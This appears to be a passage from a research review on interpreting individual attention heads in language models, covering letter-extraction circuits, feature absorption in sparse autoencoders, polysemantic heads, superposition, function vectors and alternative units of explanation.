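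García-Carrasco and colleagues patched heads one at a time and found four that mattered for all three letters of the acronym: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. They call these heads letter movers because each attends to the capital letter of the right word and raises that letter's score. Four more heads help the letter movers find the right word. Three of these, in layers 1, 2 and 4, pass information from one word's capital to the next, and head 5.8 carries it to the end of the prompt. Changing the acronym letters that the model had already produced hurt the next prediction more than changing the earlier words did, which suggests that those letters are a stronger guide to the right word.

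No earlier letter is available for the first prediction, so the model needs another way to recognise the first word. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third words hardly changed where head 8.11 attended. Attention to the start of the text had a larger influence. This attention tends to be weaker at later positions, so it provides a rough measure of position. When both it and the position embeddings were swapped between the two words, the model on average predicted the third word's letter first.

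García-Carrasco and colleagues tested whether the eight heads, about 5% of the model's 144, were enough by replacing the output of every other head with its average over the prompts. The model did as well as before, or slightly better. When they averaged the outputs of all the heads, the correct third letter scored about 1 logit below the highest-scoring alternative. When they restored only head 8.11, the correct letter scored about 2 logits above the highest-scoring alternative.

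This is good evidence that the eight heads can select the right letter, but weaker evidence that they perform the whole task. Every prompt called for a capital letter, so the averaged heads could still have signalled that a capital should come next. The score also compared the right letter only with other capitals.

The task was also easier than extracting a letter from a whole word, because García-Carrasco and colleagues chose words that GPT-2 splits after the first letter. "Cane", for example, becomes " C" and "ane", so the letter movers only had to turn " C" into "C", which is closer to copying. Two of them, 8.11 and 9.9, also copy names. The letter movers' weights support the copying interpretation, although the pattern is faint in head 8.11 by itself and is clear only when the effects of all four heads are added together.

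Later studies examined letters inside words that are a single token. Elhelo and Geva scored heads on such words in larger models, and Hiraoka and Inui tracked spelling information through the layers. García-Carrasco and colleagues had traced a full circuit for words already split into several tokens, but neither later study traced one from a whole word to one of its letters.

### Why few heads score well on last letters

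The best first-letter heads in the Pythia and Llama-3.1 models score far higher than any last-letter head. A model can still find last letters without a high-scoring head for them. Llama-3.1 70B gives 92% of last letters correctly, although its best last-letter head scores only 0.16. The best last-letter head in Llama-3.1 8B scores higher, at 0.27, but that model gets fewer than 10% right on the same prompt.

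The 70B result needs repeating, since no other model in these tests could do the task. The 8B model may fail mainly because it has to spell backwards. Its close relative Llama-3 8B spelled nearly all tokens perfectly forwards, so it must have produced their last letters too. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that success at forward spelling doesn't carry over to less familiar tasks such as spelling backwards.

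There are several possible reasons why heads score so much better on first letters, and they lead to different predictions.

| Possible reason | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Embeddings contain more information about first letters | Probes on embeddings do well on first letters and badly on last letters |
| Acronyms and initials give models more practice with first letters | A model trained on text without them loses much of its advantage on first letters |
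| MLPs work out last letters over several layers | At the word's own position, the last letter becomes readable in later layers than the first |
| Heads write last letters in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't translate | Probes trained on heads' outputs find last letters even where relation scores are low |

The embedding probes support this explanation, but Hiraoka and Inui tested only the first five letters of each word, which reach just the middle of a nine-letter word. The last letter might be easier to predict than the fifth, because English has many common endings. The same probes could be trained on last letters, provided the list leaves out word fragments such as "immedi".

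Hiraoka and Inui report that a linear classifier could not extract letters from the embeddings, so they used a small neural network. A head's OV matrix is also linear, which suggests that it shouldn't be able to extract letters from raw embeddings either. Most of the relation scores include the first MLP, which could have made the letters easier to extract. But the scores for Llama-3.1 70B leave it out, and that model's best first-letter head still scores 0.95. The results may not conflict, because the models differ and a relation score is more lenient, requiring only that the letter be among the top 25 tokens. Training a linear probe on the 70B model's embeddings and scoring it the same way would show whether they do.

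**Practice with acronyms.** Sato and Sasano's results give little support to the idea that models learn first letters from acronyms, even though knowing those letters would help a model predict "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". In one experiment, they cut ordinary English words into three-letter pieces. The probe scored 80.3% on pieces from later in a word but only 50.1%, no better than guessing, on pieces from the beginning. Web text contains plenty of acronyms, but they evidently weren't enough to teach this model the letters at the start of words. A much larger model might learn more from them, and the probe only tested whether a letter occurred anywhere in the piece.

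Tokenization can even make a token's last letter easier to predict than its first. With randomised letters and a tokenizer limited to tokens of at most three letters, the probe scored 49.8% on the first letter of a three-letter token that starts a word, and 90.6% on its last letter. The last letter affects how the tokenizer splits the text that follows, whereas nothing in the word comes before the first letter. This effect should be weaker for the whole words on Elhelo and Geva's lists, which usually have a space after them. Still, the result weakens the argument that text generally contains more information about first letters.

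A model may extract a word's last letter in several steps. MLPs could add "d" to the vector at "bend", and a later head could then copy it to where the model needs it, much as the letter movers do in GPT-2 small. That head would still have a low last-letter score. The damage from switching off the MLP neurons for later letters fits this account. So do the low correlations between heads' weights and outputs for last letters, even with attention fixed on the word itself.

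This is the most plausible of the four explanations, but the ablation results don't distinguish it from the other three. Ablating the heads that scored highest for each letter left Llama-3.1 70B with most of its accuracy on that letter. The model may therefore use several steps for both letters, even though some of its heads could extract the first letter directly.

**Translation into tokens.** Relation scores use the same 26 letters and the same cut-off for first and last letters. The unembedding matrix can reveal letters, since it does so for first letters. This explanation therefore requires heads to write last letters differently, perhaps because they do it in early layers and later layers turn the result into a token. None of these studies trained probes on the outputs of individual heads, which would test this directly.

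Activation patching could distinguish between most of these explanations in Llama-3.1 70B. "Bread" and "brick" have the same first letter but different last letters. A researcher could run the backwards prompt on both words and patch each MLP's output at "brick" into the run on "bread". If the answer shifts from "d" to "k", that MLP's output carries information that determines the last letter. Patching each head's output at the final arrow would then show which heads supply the letter. If a head shifts the answer but has a low last-letter score, the researcher can check whether its weights copy letter tokens. If they do, the head is finishing an extraction that earlier layers began. If they don't, a probe on the head's output can test whether it writes the letter in another form. The same procedure with "bread" and "cloud", which share a last letter, would trace the first letter for comparison.

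### What first letters revealed about other labels

Chanin and colleagues used first letters to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a common tool for breaking a model's internal vectors into interpretable parts. An SAE approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction has a unit, called a latent, that is active when the SAE uses that direction. Researchers often label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

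In layer 3 of Gemma-2 2B, one latent appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A latent that responds to variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction contained a small component of "starts with S", but it was about five times as active on this word as the first latent usually is, so it contributed about as much information about the letter.

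An ablation confirmed that this contribution mattered. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before switching it off. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has taken over part of the general latent's function.

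Absorption happens because training penalises an SAE for using many latents at once. "Short" always starts with S, so one latent can represent both the word and its first letter with a smaller penalty than two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE stopped using the general latent whenever the specific one was active. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

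Someone who read only the strongest examples would have no reason to doubt the label "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues could find the exceptions because they knew the first letter of every token.

Attention heads have no such penalty on how many are active, so we have no particular reason to expect absorption among them. But a label for a head can have similar gaps. The best first-letter head in Llama-3.1 8B scores 0.89, so it misses about 26 of the 238 words. The score doesn't show whether the missed words have something in common, such as a particular first letter, or whether another head covers them. A list of each head's misses would answer both questions without new experiments, since the scoring already checks every word. Removing the head should do more damage on the words it gets right than on the ones it misses.

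Chanin and colleagues also counted false positives, where a latent for one letter was active on words that start with another. Latents in the sparsest SAEs tended to have few false positives but miss many words, while the reverse was true in the least sparse SAEs. A relation score can't detect false positives because it counts only how often the right letter is among the top tokens.

Suppose 30 words on a list start with "s", and a head ranks "s" among its top tokens for all 30 but also for 120 other words. The head gets 100% of the "s" words right, but "s" is the correct first letter for only 20% of the words for which the head promotes it. In the extreme case, a head promotes the same letters for every word. Reporting both percentages for each letter would expose such heads and show whether a high overall score comes from a few common letters.

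## Whether a single head is the right unit of explanation

Three possibilities cast doubt on explanations of the form "this head does X". A head could pass every test for extracting first letters but do something different on a number or a line break. It could do only part of the extraction, with other heads doing the rest. And the model's performance could depend on the head even though the head doesn't carry the information its label implies.

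### One head with several jobs

Elhelo and Geva counted how many of their relation heads implement or suppress relations from more than one of their four categories.

| Model | Relation heads with more than one category |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11% |

They conclude that the share generally falls as models get larger. Kadem and Zheng hold the opposite view, that each head seems to have more functions in larger models. The table doesn't settle the question, because the share is the same in both Pythia models and in both Llama-3.1 models, the only comparisons within a family. It falls only between families, which also differ in training data and, for Llama-3.1, in the cut-off k and the sharing of weights between heads.

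The count can also overstate how many jobs a head does. Suppose a head promotes any word closely related to the one it reads, such as "walk" and "walked" for "walk", and "water" and "agua" for "water". It could then score on copying, past tenses and Spanish translation, which belong to three different categories, although one description covers everything it does. The count leaves out any job outside the twenty relations, so it can be too low as well.

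Looking at features instead of word lists gives a much higher figure. Researchers examined the ten sparse-autoencoder features to which each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small seemed to contribute most, and judged that more than 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. Ten features are a small sample, though, and deciding whether they are related takes judgment. All ten features of one head promoted words that suit the topic of the text, but the researchers counted the head as doing several tasks because some of the topics were unrelated.

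Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a clearer case in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. HeadVis is a tool for viewing where a head attends across a broad sample of text, instead of on prompts written for one task. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps to measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. In the broader sample, the same head also did two other things:

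- The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attended from the second to the first.
- It often did the same with long words, for example attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

Luger and colleagues checked whether these behaviours also differ inside the head. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote the most, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors vary most. Years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three sets. They are therefore fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated jobs.

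Even a behaviour that seems easy to describe can have unexpected limits. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Nothing in the attention patterns or their analysis of individual examples had indicated this limit.

A head can do several jobs and still keep their outputs distinguishable to later layers, because it can write in many different directions. A head in GPT-2 xl can write along 64 dimensions, so it could use some for names and others for digits. A single MLP neuron can't do this because it always writes the same vector, multiplied by a positive or negative number. If a neuron responds to both names and digits, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two.

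### Several jobs, or one job described too narrowly

Luger and colleagues' results count against the idea that two of the line-width head's three behaviours come from a general rule for joining the pieces of a split string. Such a rule could explain both because the tokenizer splits years as well as long words. But when they looked for the features that the head's QK matrix pairs most strongly with a feature that represents years, all of them were about years too. A head with a general rule should also have paired the year feature with features for parts of words.

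Another head from the same model supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic researchers had found it in multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies that answer's letter. When Luger and colleagues viewed it on ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The head also picked out labels in sentiment classification and content in dialogues. In every case, its OV matrix copied what the head attended to, and its QK matrix seemed to match something the model was about to output with content that earlier layers had marked as relevant.

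Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one broad job across multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification, but they aren't convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test on new examples. The head's key weights map the "relevant content" features from both tasks to nearly the same place, even though these features are almost at right angles in the residual stream. Its queries, keys and outputs also form one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters. However, the features involved in the two tasks don't overlap, which might suggest two jobs.

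The same question arises for heads 8.11 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small, which copy names in one kind of prompt and capital letters in another. "Copies the item that the context picks out" is probably a better description than two separate labels, since the OV matrix copies in both cases. Induction heads support this kind of description. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found one that matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and raises the score of another line break. An ordinary induction head works only when the same word occurs twice, but it copies the token it attends to in the same way.

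A broader description of a head is better only if it still rules out some behaviour. "Helps to predict the next word" fits every useful head, so we can't use it to predict what any particular head will do. If head 9.9 copies whatever the context picks out, it should also copy ordinary lower-case words in suitable sentences, which researchers can test. They could also find the directions in its OV matrix that matter for copying names and remove only those. If the head still copies capital letters, it uses separate parts of its weights for the two tasks.

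Prompts written for one behaviour can also give an impressive result that explains little of what a head does on other text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences stating that five cities are all in one country, although one of the cities wasn't. In 98% of them, one head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. On ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to see. Some examples weren't about places, and others mentioned only places from one region.

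Part of the reason is that the head responds to information that earlier heads have added at a position, which a reader can't see from the words. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had added information about Zambia to the vector at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

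### One job spread over several heads

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) identified the heads that carry the name from its first mention to the end of the prompt. They then weakened a feature that marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle, but only in its effect on where those heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave common aunts' names instead.

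To get this result, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they also froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suggest that, without the freezing, other heads started to attend to "Sally" when the first heads stopped, which is a form of self-repair.

This kind of spreading isn't a serious problem for explanations based on heads. If thirty heads each copy the name, a claim about one of them is incomplete, but a claim about all thirty may be correct. Elhelo and Geva also found, by looking at the weights, that many heads encode the same relation to different degrees.

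Some of this duplication comes from the model's design. In Llama-3.1, the heads in a group share value weights and often implement the same relation. But their output weights are separate, and Elhelo and Geva found that one head in a group may suppress what another promotes. For these models, it makes sense to test the group as well as its members. If one head raises "b" for "bend" and another in the group lowers it, scores for the single heads won't measure how much the group changes the prediction.

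A harder problem arises if no head's behaviour makes sense by itself. In attention superposition, a layer does more jobs than it has heads by using a different combination of heads for each job. Suppose a layer with four heads does six jobs, and a different pair of heads does each job. The invented table below lists the tokens that each head raises by 1 when it attends to "Mary".

| Head | Tokens raised |
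|---|---|
| A | Mary, m, y |
| B | Mary, a, MARY |
| C | m, a, she |
| D | y, MARY, she |

If only A and B attend to "Mary", the name gets 2 and no other token gets more than 1, so the layer copies the name. If only A and C attend to it, "m" gets 2 and the layer gives the first letter. Head A contributes to both tasks but does neither alone, because it raises the name, the first letter and the last letter equally. If a hit only required the correct token to be among the ten highest, A would score 100% on all three relations. Removing A would impair three tasks and leave the other three intact.

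Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for signs of superposition in an 18-layer model. They trained features to imitate a layer of the model. Each feature detects something at one position and writes something at another, using its own weighted mix of the heads' attention patterns to move between them. They then trained a version in which every feature had to use a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well, and its features linked unrelated words more often.

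These results are suggestive, but they don't distinguish superposition from duplication. If three heads each copy names independently, a feature that can use all three will match the layer's output better than one tied to a single head. Jermyn and colleagues present their results as preliminary and say this one made them moderately more confident in superposition.

They also found evidence of features that extend across layers. One autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders for the same accuracy. This comparison has a similar weakness. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so the value vectors of both layers probably contain much of the same information. A joint autoencoder can represent that shared information once, even if the heads in the two layers don't work together.

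Anthropic's researchers have since been more cautious about superposition. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, wrote that they still suspected some functions are spread across several heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. A convincing example would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. The line-width heads don't qualify, because each can be understood by itself.

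### Four tests of a claim about a head

Even when a head seems to perform one function on its own, the usual evidence may not establish what that function is. Quirke separates four kinds of evidence. He tested a head in Qwen2.5 7B for clock-time arithmetic, which here means finding the time a certain number of hours before or after another time. The head passed the first three tests and failed the last.

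| Test | What the researcher does | Result for time arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removes heads and compares the damage with other tasks | Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 on other tasks |
| Decodability | Trains a simple classifier to read the task from the heads' outputs | Across Qwen's types of problem, the classifier was right 77–91% of the time |
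| Repair | Removes a head, then restores its normal output at some positions | For the leading head, restoring the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, and restoring the answer positions repaired 6% |
| Transfer | Moves the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The addition answer's log-probability rose by 1.209, but output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338 |

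Moving the head's output also raised the scores of wrong answers in the right format. The head is in the model's first layer, where it can read only token embeddings, so it may well supply basic information that many later components need.

Quirke applied these tests to three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The tasks covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times, giving 15 combinations of model and task. He ran the full transfer test on about eight of these. He reports eight heads or sets of heads that were needed, readable and repairable at the prompt positions, but none clearly transferred the computation. In some cases the transfer had almost no effect. For example, restoring one Llama head repaired all of its damage on digit problems, but moving its output to another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability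 by only 0.001.

Another head, in layer 23 of Qwen, shows how a task label can mislead, because the results fit "supports the answer" better than "does arithmetic". Removing five heads, including this one, damaged arithmetic, and this head caused most of the damage. Restoring its output at the answer positions repaired all of the damage it had caused, while restoring it at the prompt positions repaired 2%. On a larger set of problems, removing the heads spoiled 9.2% of arithmetic answers and up to 10% of answers on other tasks, mainly times.

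None of the tested heads was chosen for copying words or extracting letters, and the results don't transfer directly to such heads. Quirke looked for a head whose output determines which operation the model performs. A name-copying head's output only needs to carry the name, not the instruction to copy, because the copying is built into the head's weights. Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the output carries the name by swapping value vectors, and the heads passed.

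For letters, a similar test would take a head's output from a prompt asking for the first letter of "bread" and insert it into the same prompt for "cloud". If the head carries the letter, the model's score for "b" should rise. In a model that can also identify last letters, a useful control would insert the head's output from a prompt asking for the last letter of "crab". If that raises the score for "b" just as much, the head carries a letter to the answer, and other components determine which letter of the word it should be.

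### Function vectors

Some attention heads carry information about a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Researchers can extract this information as a compact representation called a function vector. When they add the vector to the model's internal vectors on another prompt, the model can do the task even if that prompt contains no examples of it.

Researchers average each head's output over many prompts that contain examples of the task, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", to find which heads are involved. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that "hot" goes with "short" and the examples no longer show the rule. If putting one head's average output into the shuffled prompt makes the right answer more likely, that head carries information about the task. The average can't simply contain the answer to the new question, because it comes from prompts with many different words.

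According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), the heads with the largest effect attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Induction heads would do this too, but several of the largest-effect heads in GPT-J don't behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads for each function didn't overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the functions aren't independent. In most models, function-vector heads scored higher on induction than about 90–95% of all heads.

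This correlation makes ablation results hard to interpret. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores made models worse at learning from examples, which seemed to confirm that they need induction heads for this. But Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads if the top function-vector heads were left in place. Removing function-vector heads still did considerable damage when the top induction heads remained. Much of the original effect had come from heads that scored highly as both induction and function-vector heads.

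A head's function can also change during training, so a label describes one head in one version of a model. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

Quirke used a function vector to check that his method could detect a transfer. On prompts that left the task open, adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same vector never changed the answer. All his transfer tests on heads also used prompts with a conflicting instruction, to subtract, so a head might carry a task and still be unable to override it.

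As a second check, Quirke trained three tiny models to add and subtract single digits. In one of them, an internal vector carried the choice of operation, and changing it raised the share of answers that followed the new operation from 4% to 94%. The best control reached 33%. The other two models didn't clearly form such a vector, so they couldn't serve as a check. Both checks involved the residual stream and not the outputs of single heads, so he leaves open whether other heads, MLPs or groups of components carry the choice of operation.

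### Alternatives to heads

If one head does several jobs, or several heads share one job, researchers can look for better units of explanation. Four approaches divide the model differently, and each lacks some advantage of using heads.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the output of a whole attention layer can separate two functions of one head, and can combine the contributions of several heads to one function. Jermyn and colleagues found that most of the resulting features are easy to interpret and that some are for induction. But the features show only what arrives at a position, not why any head attended where it did. They also can't be assigned to fixed heads, because each head's contribution to a feature changes from prompt to prompt.

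Copying fits this approach poorly. Each feature writes along a single direction, but a head that copies names needs many directions to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues point out that the autoencoder therefore splits copying into many features, although it may be better to treat it as one behaviour. One feature might repeat "Mary" and another "John". A list of such features would not show that the same matrix also copies a name that has not appeared in that role before.

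**Singular directions within a head.** A head's OV matrix is exactly equal to a sum of simpler parts, which its singular value decomposition provides:

$$x\,W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

Each part measures how far the input x points in the direction u_i, multiplies this by the strength σ_i and writes the result along v_i. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) learned which parts GPT-2 small needs for a task by giving each one a weight between 0 and 1, rewarding small weights and penalising changes to the model's predictions. For the sentence about Mary and John, a small subset of directions accounted for most of the name-mover heads' contribution, and the researchers interpreted these directions as several overlapping functions.

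This method needs no autoencoder, and the parts add up to the original matrix. But it requires the directions to be at right angles to each other, and a model's functions may not be. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi acknowledge that some directions are hard to interpret. When Quirke applied the same decomposition to the outputs of heads, the strongest directions sometimes reflected the wording of the prompt rather than the operation.

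The method would not work on an ideal copying head. Such a head multiplies everything in some part of the space by the same factor, so all the nonzero strengths σ_i are equal. Other sets of directions for that part of the space then give exactly the same matrix. The decomposition's choice among them is arbitrary, so no single direction has a meaning of its own. Real copying heads aren't ideal, but the closer a head comes to pure copying, the less its individual directions are likely to explain.

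**Features that explain attention.** Kamath and colleagues keep the heads but describe what they respond to in terms of features. An attention score depends on the vector at the position that attends, x_q, and the vector at the position it attends to, x_k. If autoencoders approximate these as sums of features f_i and g_j with activations a_i and b_j, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

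$$x_q\,W_{QK}\,x_k^{T} \approx \sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\;f_i\,W_{QK}\,g_j^{T}$$

In the sentence about Aunt Sally, the pairs with large contributions suggest that the heads use two rules, one for attending to names in general and one for attending to the names of aunts and uncles. This fills the largest gap in MAPS, which scores what a head writes but not where it attends.

This method requires autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer, and whatever they fail to reconstruct remains as an unexplained error. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues showed that heads attend to a feature for "correct answer", but they couldn't trace in depth how the model produces that feature because the error terms obscured its inputs. The sum also gives the score before the softmax, so explaining why a head attends to one word rather than another requires the other words' scores too.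 Each analysis covers only one prompt. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on that prompt and don't generally expect it to be the heads' only role on other prompts.

**Weight-sparse models.** In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which makes the models easier to analyze. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of a model that could do the task. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

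One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two MLP neurons detect the opening quote and record whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the detector to find the quote and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections. The head still matters, but the explanation is in terms of the individual channels within it that search and copy.

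Gao and colleagues used a more complex circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal. The model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Few descriptions of attention heads have led to such a specific prediction of failure.

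Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Some parts of sparse models still do several jobs. A circuit in a sparse model also doesn't explain head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. To connect sparse models to ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with maps between their internal vectors. When they changed the quote type in a sparse model and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other quotation mark. A second test, on when to write a colon, had a weaker effect, and they describe this work as preliminary.

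### The case for heads

Heads are part of the model, whereas an autoencoder's features depend on its size and training. Two groups that study head 9.9 in GPT-2 small are studying the same object, and either can recompute its relation score from the published weights. A researcher can also remove a head's output exactly, without training anything first. This makes it practical to score all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1 70B for twenty relations.

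A head is a real part of the model, but so is every weight, so this isn't enough to make a head a good unit of explanation. Being able to remove a head exactly also doesn't make the test precise. Removing the line-width head would affect line breaks, years and long words at once, so a researcher who measured only one of them would misjudge what the model had lost.

A better argument for treating the head as the unit is that it is the smallest part of a transformer with its own attention pattern. Every singular direction in a head's OV matrix receives the same weighted average of the text, so the directions all read from the same places, though they can write different things. A claim such as "reads the name that occurs only once" therefore has to be about a head or a group of heads, but a claim about what happens to the information afterwards can be about something smaller, such as a single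 direction.

For copying names, this favours keeping the head as the unit of explanation and specifying the contexts in which it copies. The argument is weaker for first letters, because nobody has shown whether a head with a high first-letter score uses one mechanism for every letter or different parts of its weights for different letters.

Luger and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle such cases. A researcher would split a head with several jobs into smaller heads, one for each job, and check that together they reproduce the original output. They suggest starting with heads like the one that handles line widths, years and long words, because its behaviours are easy to separate. A first-letter head would be another good candidate, since a researcher could quickly check each new head's letters against word lists.
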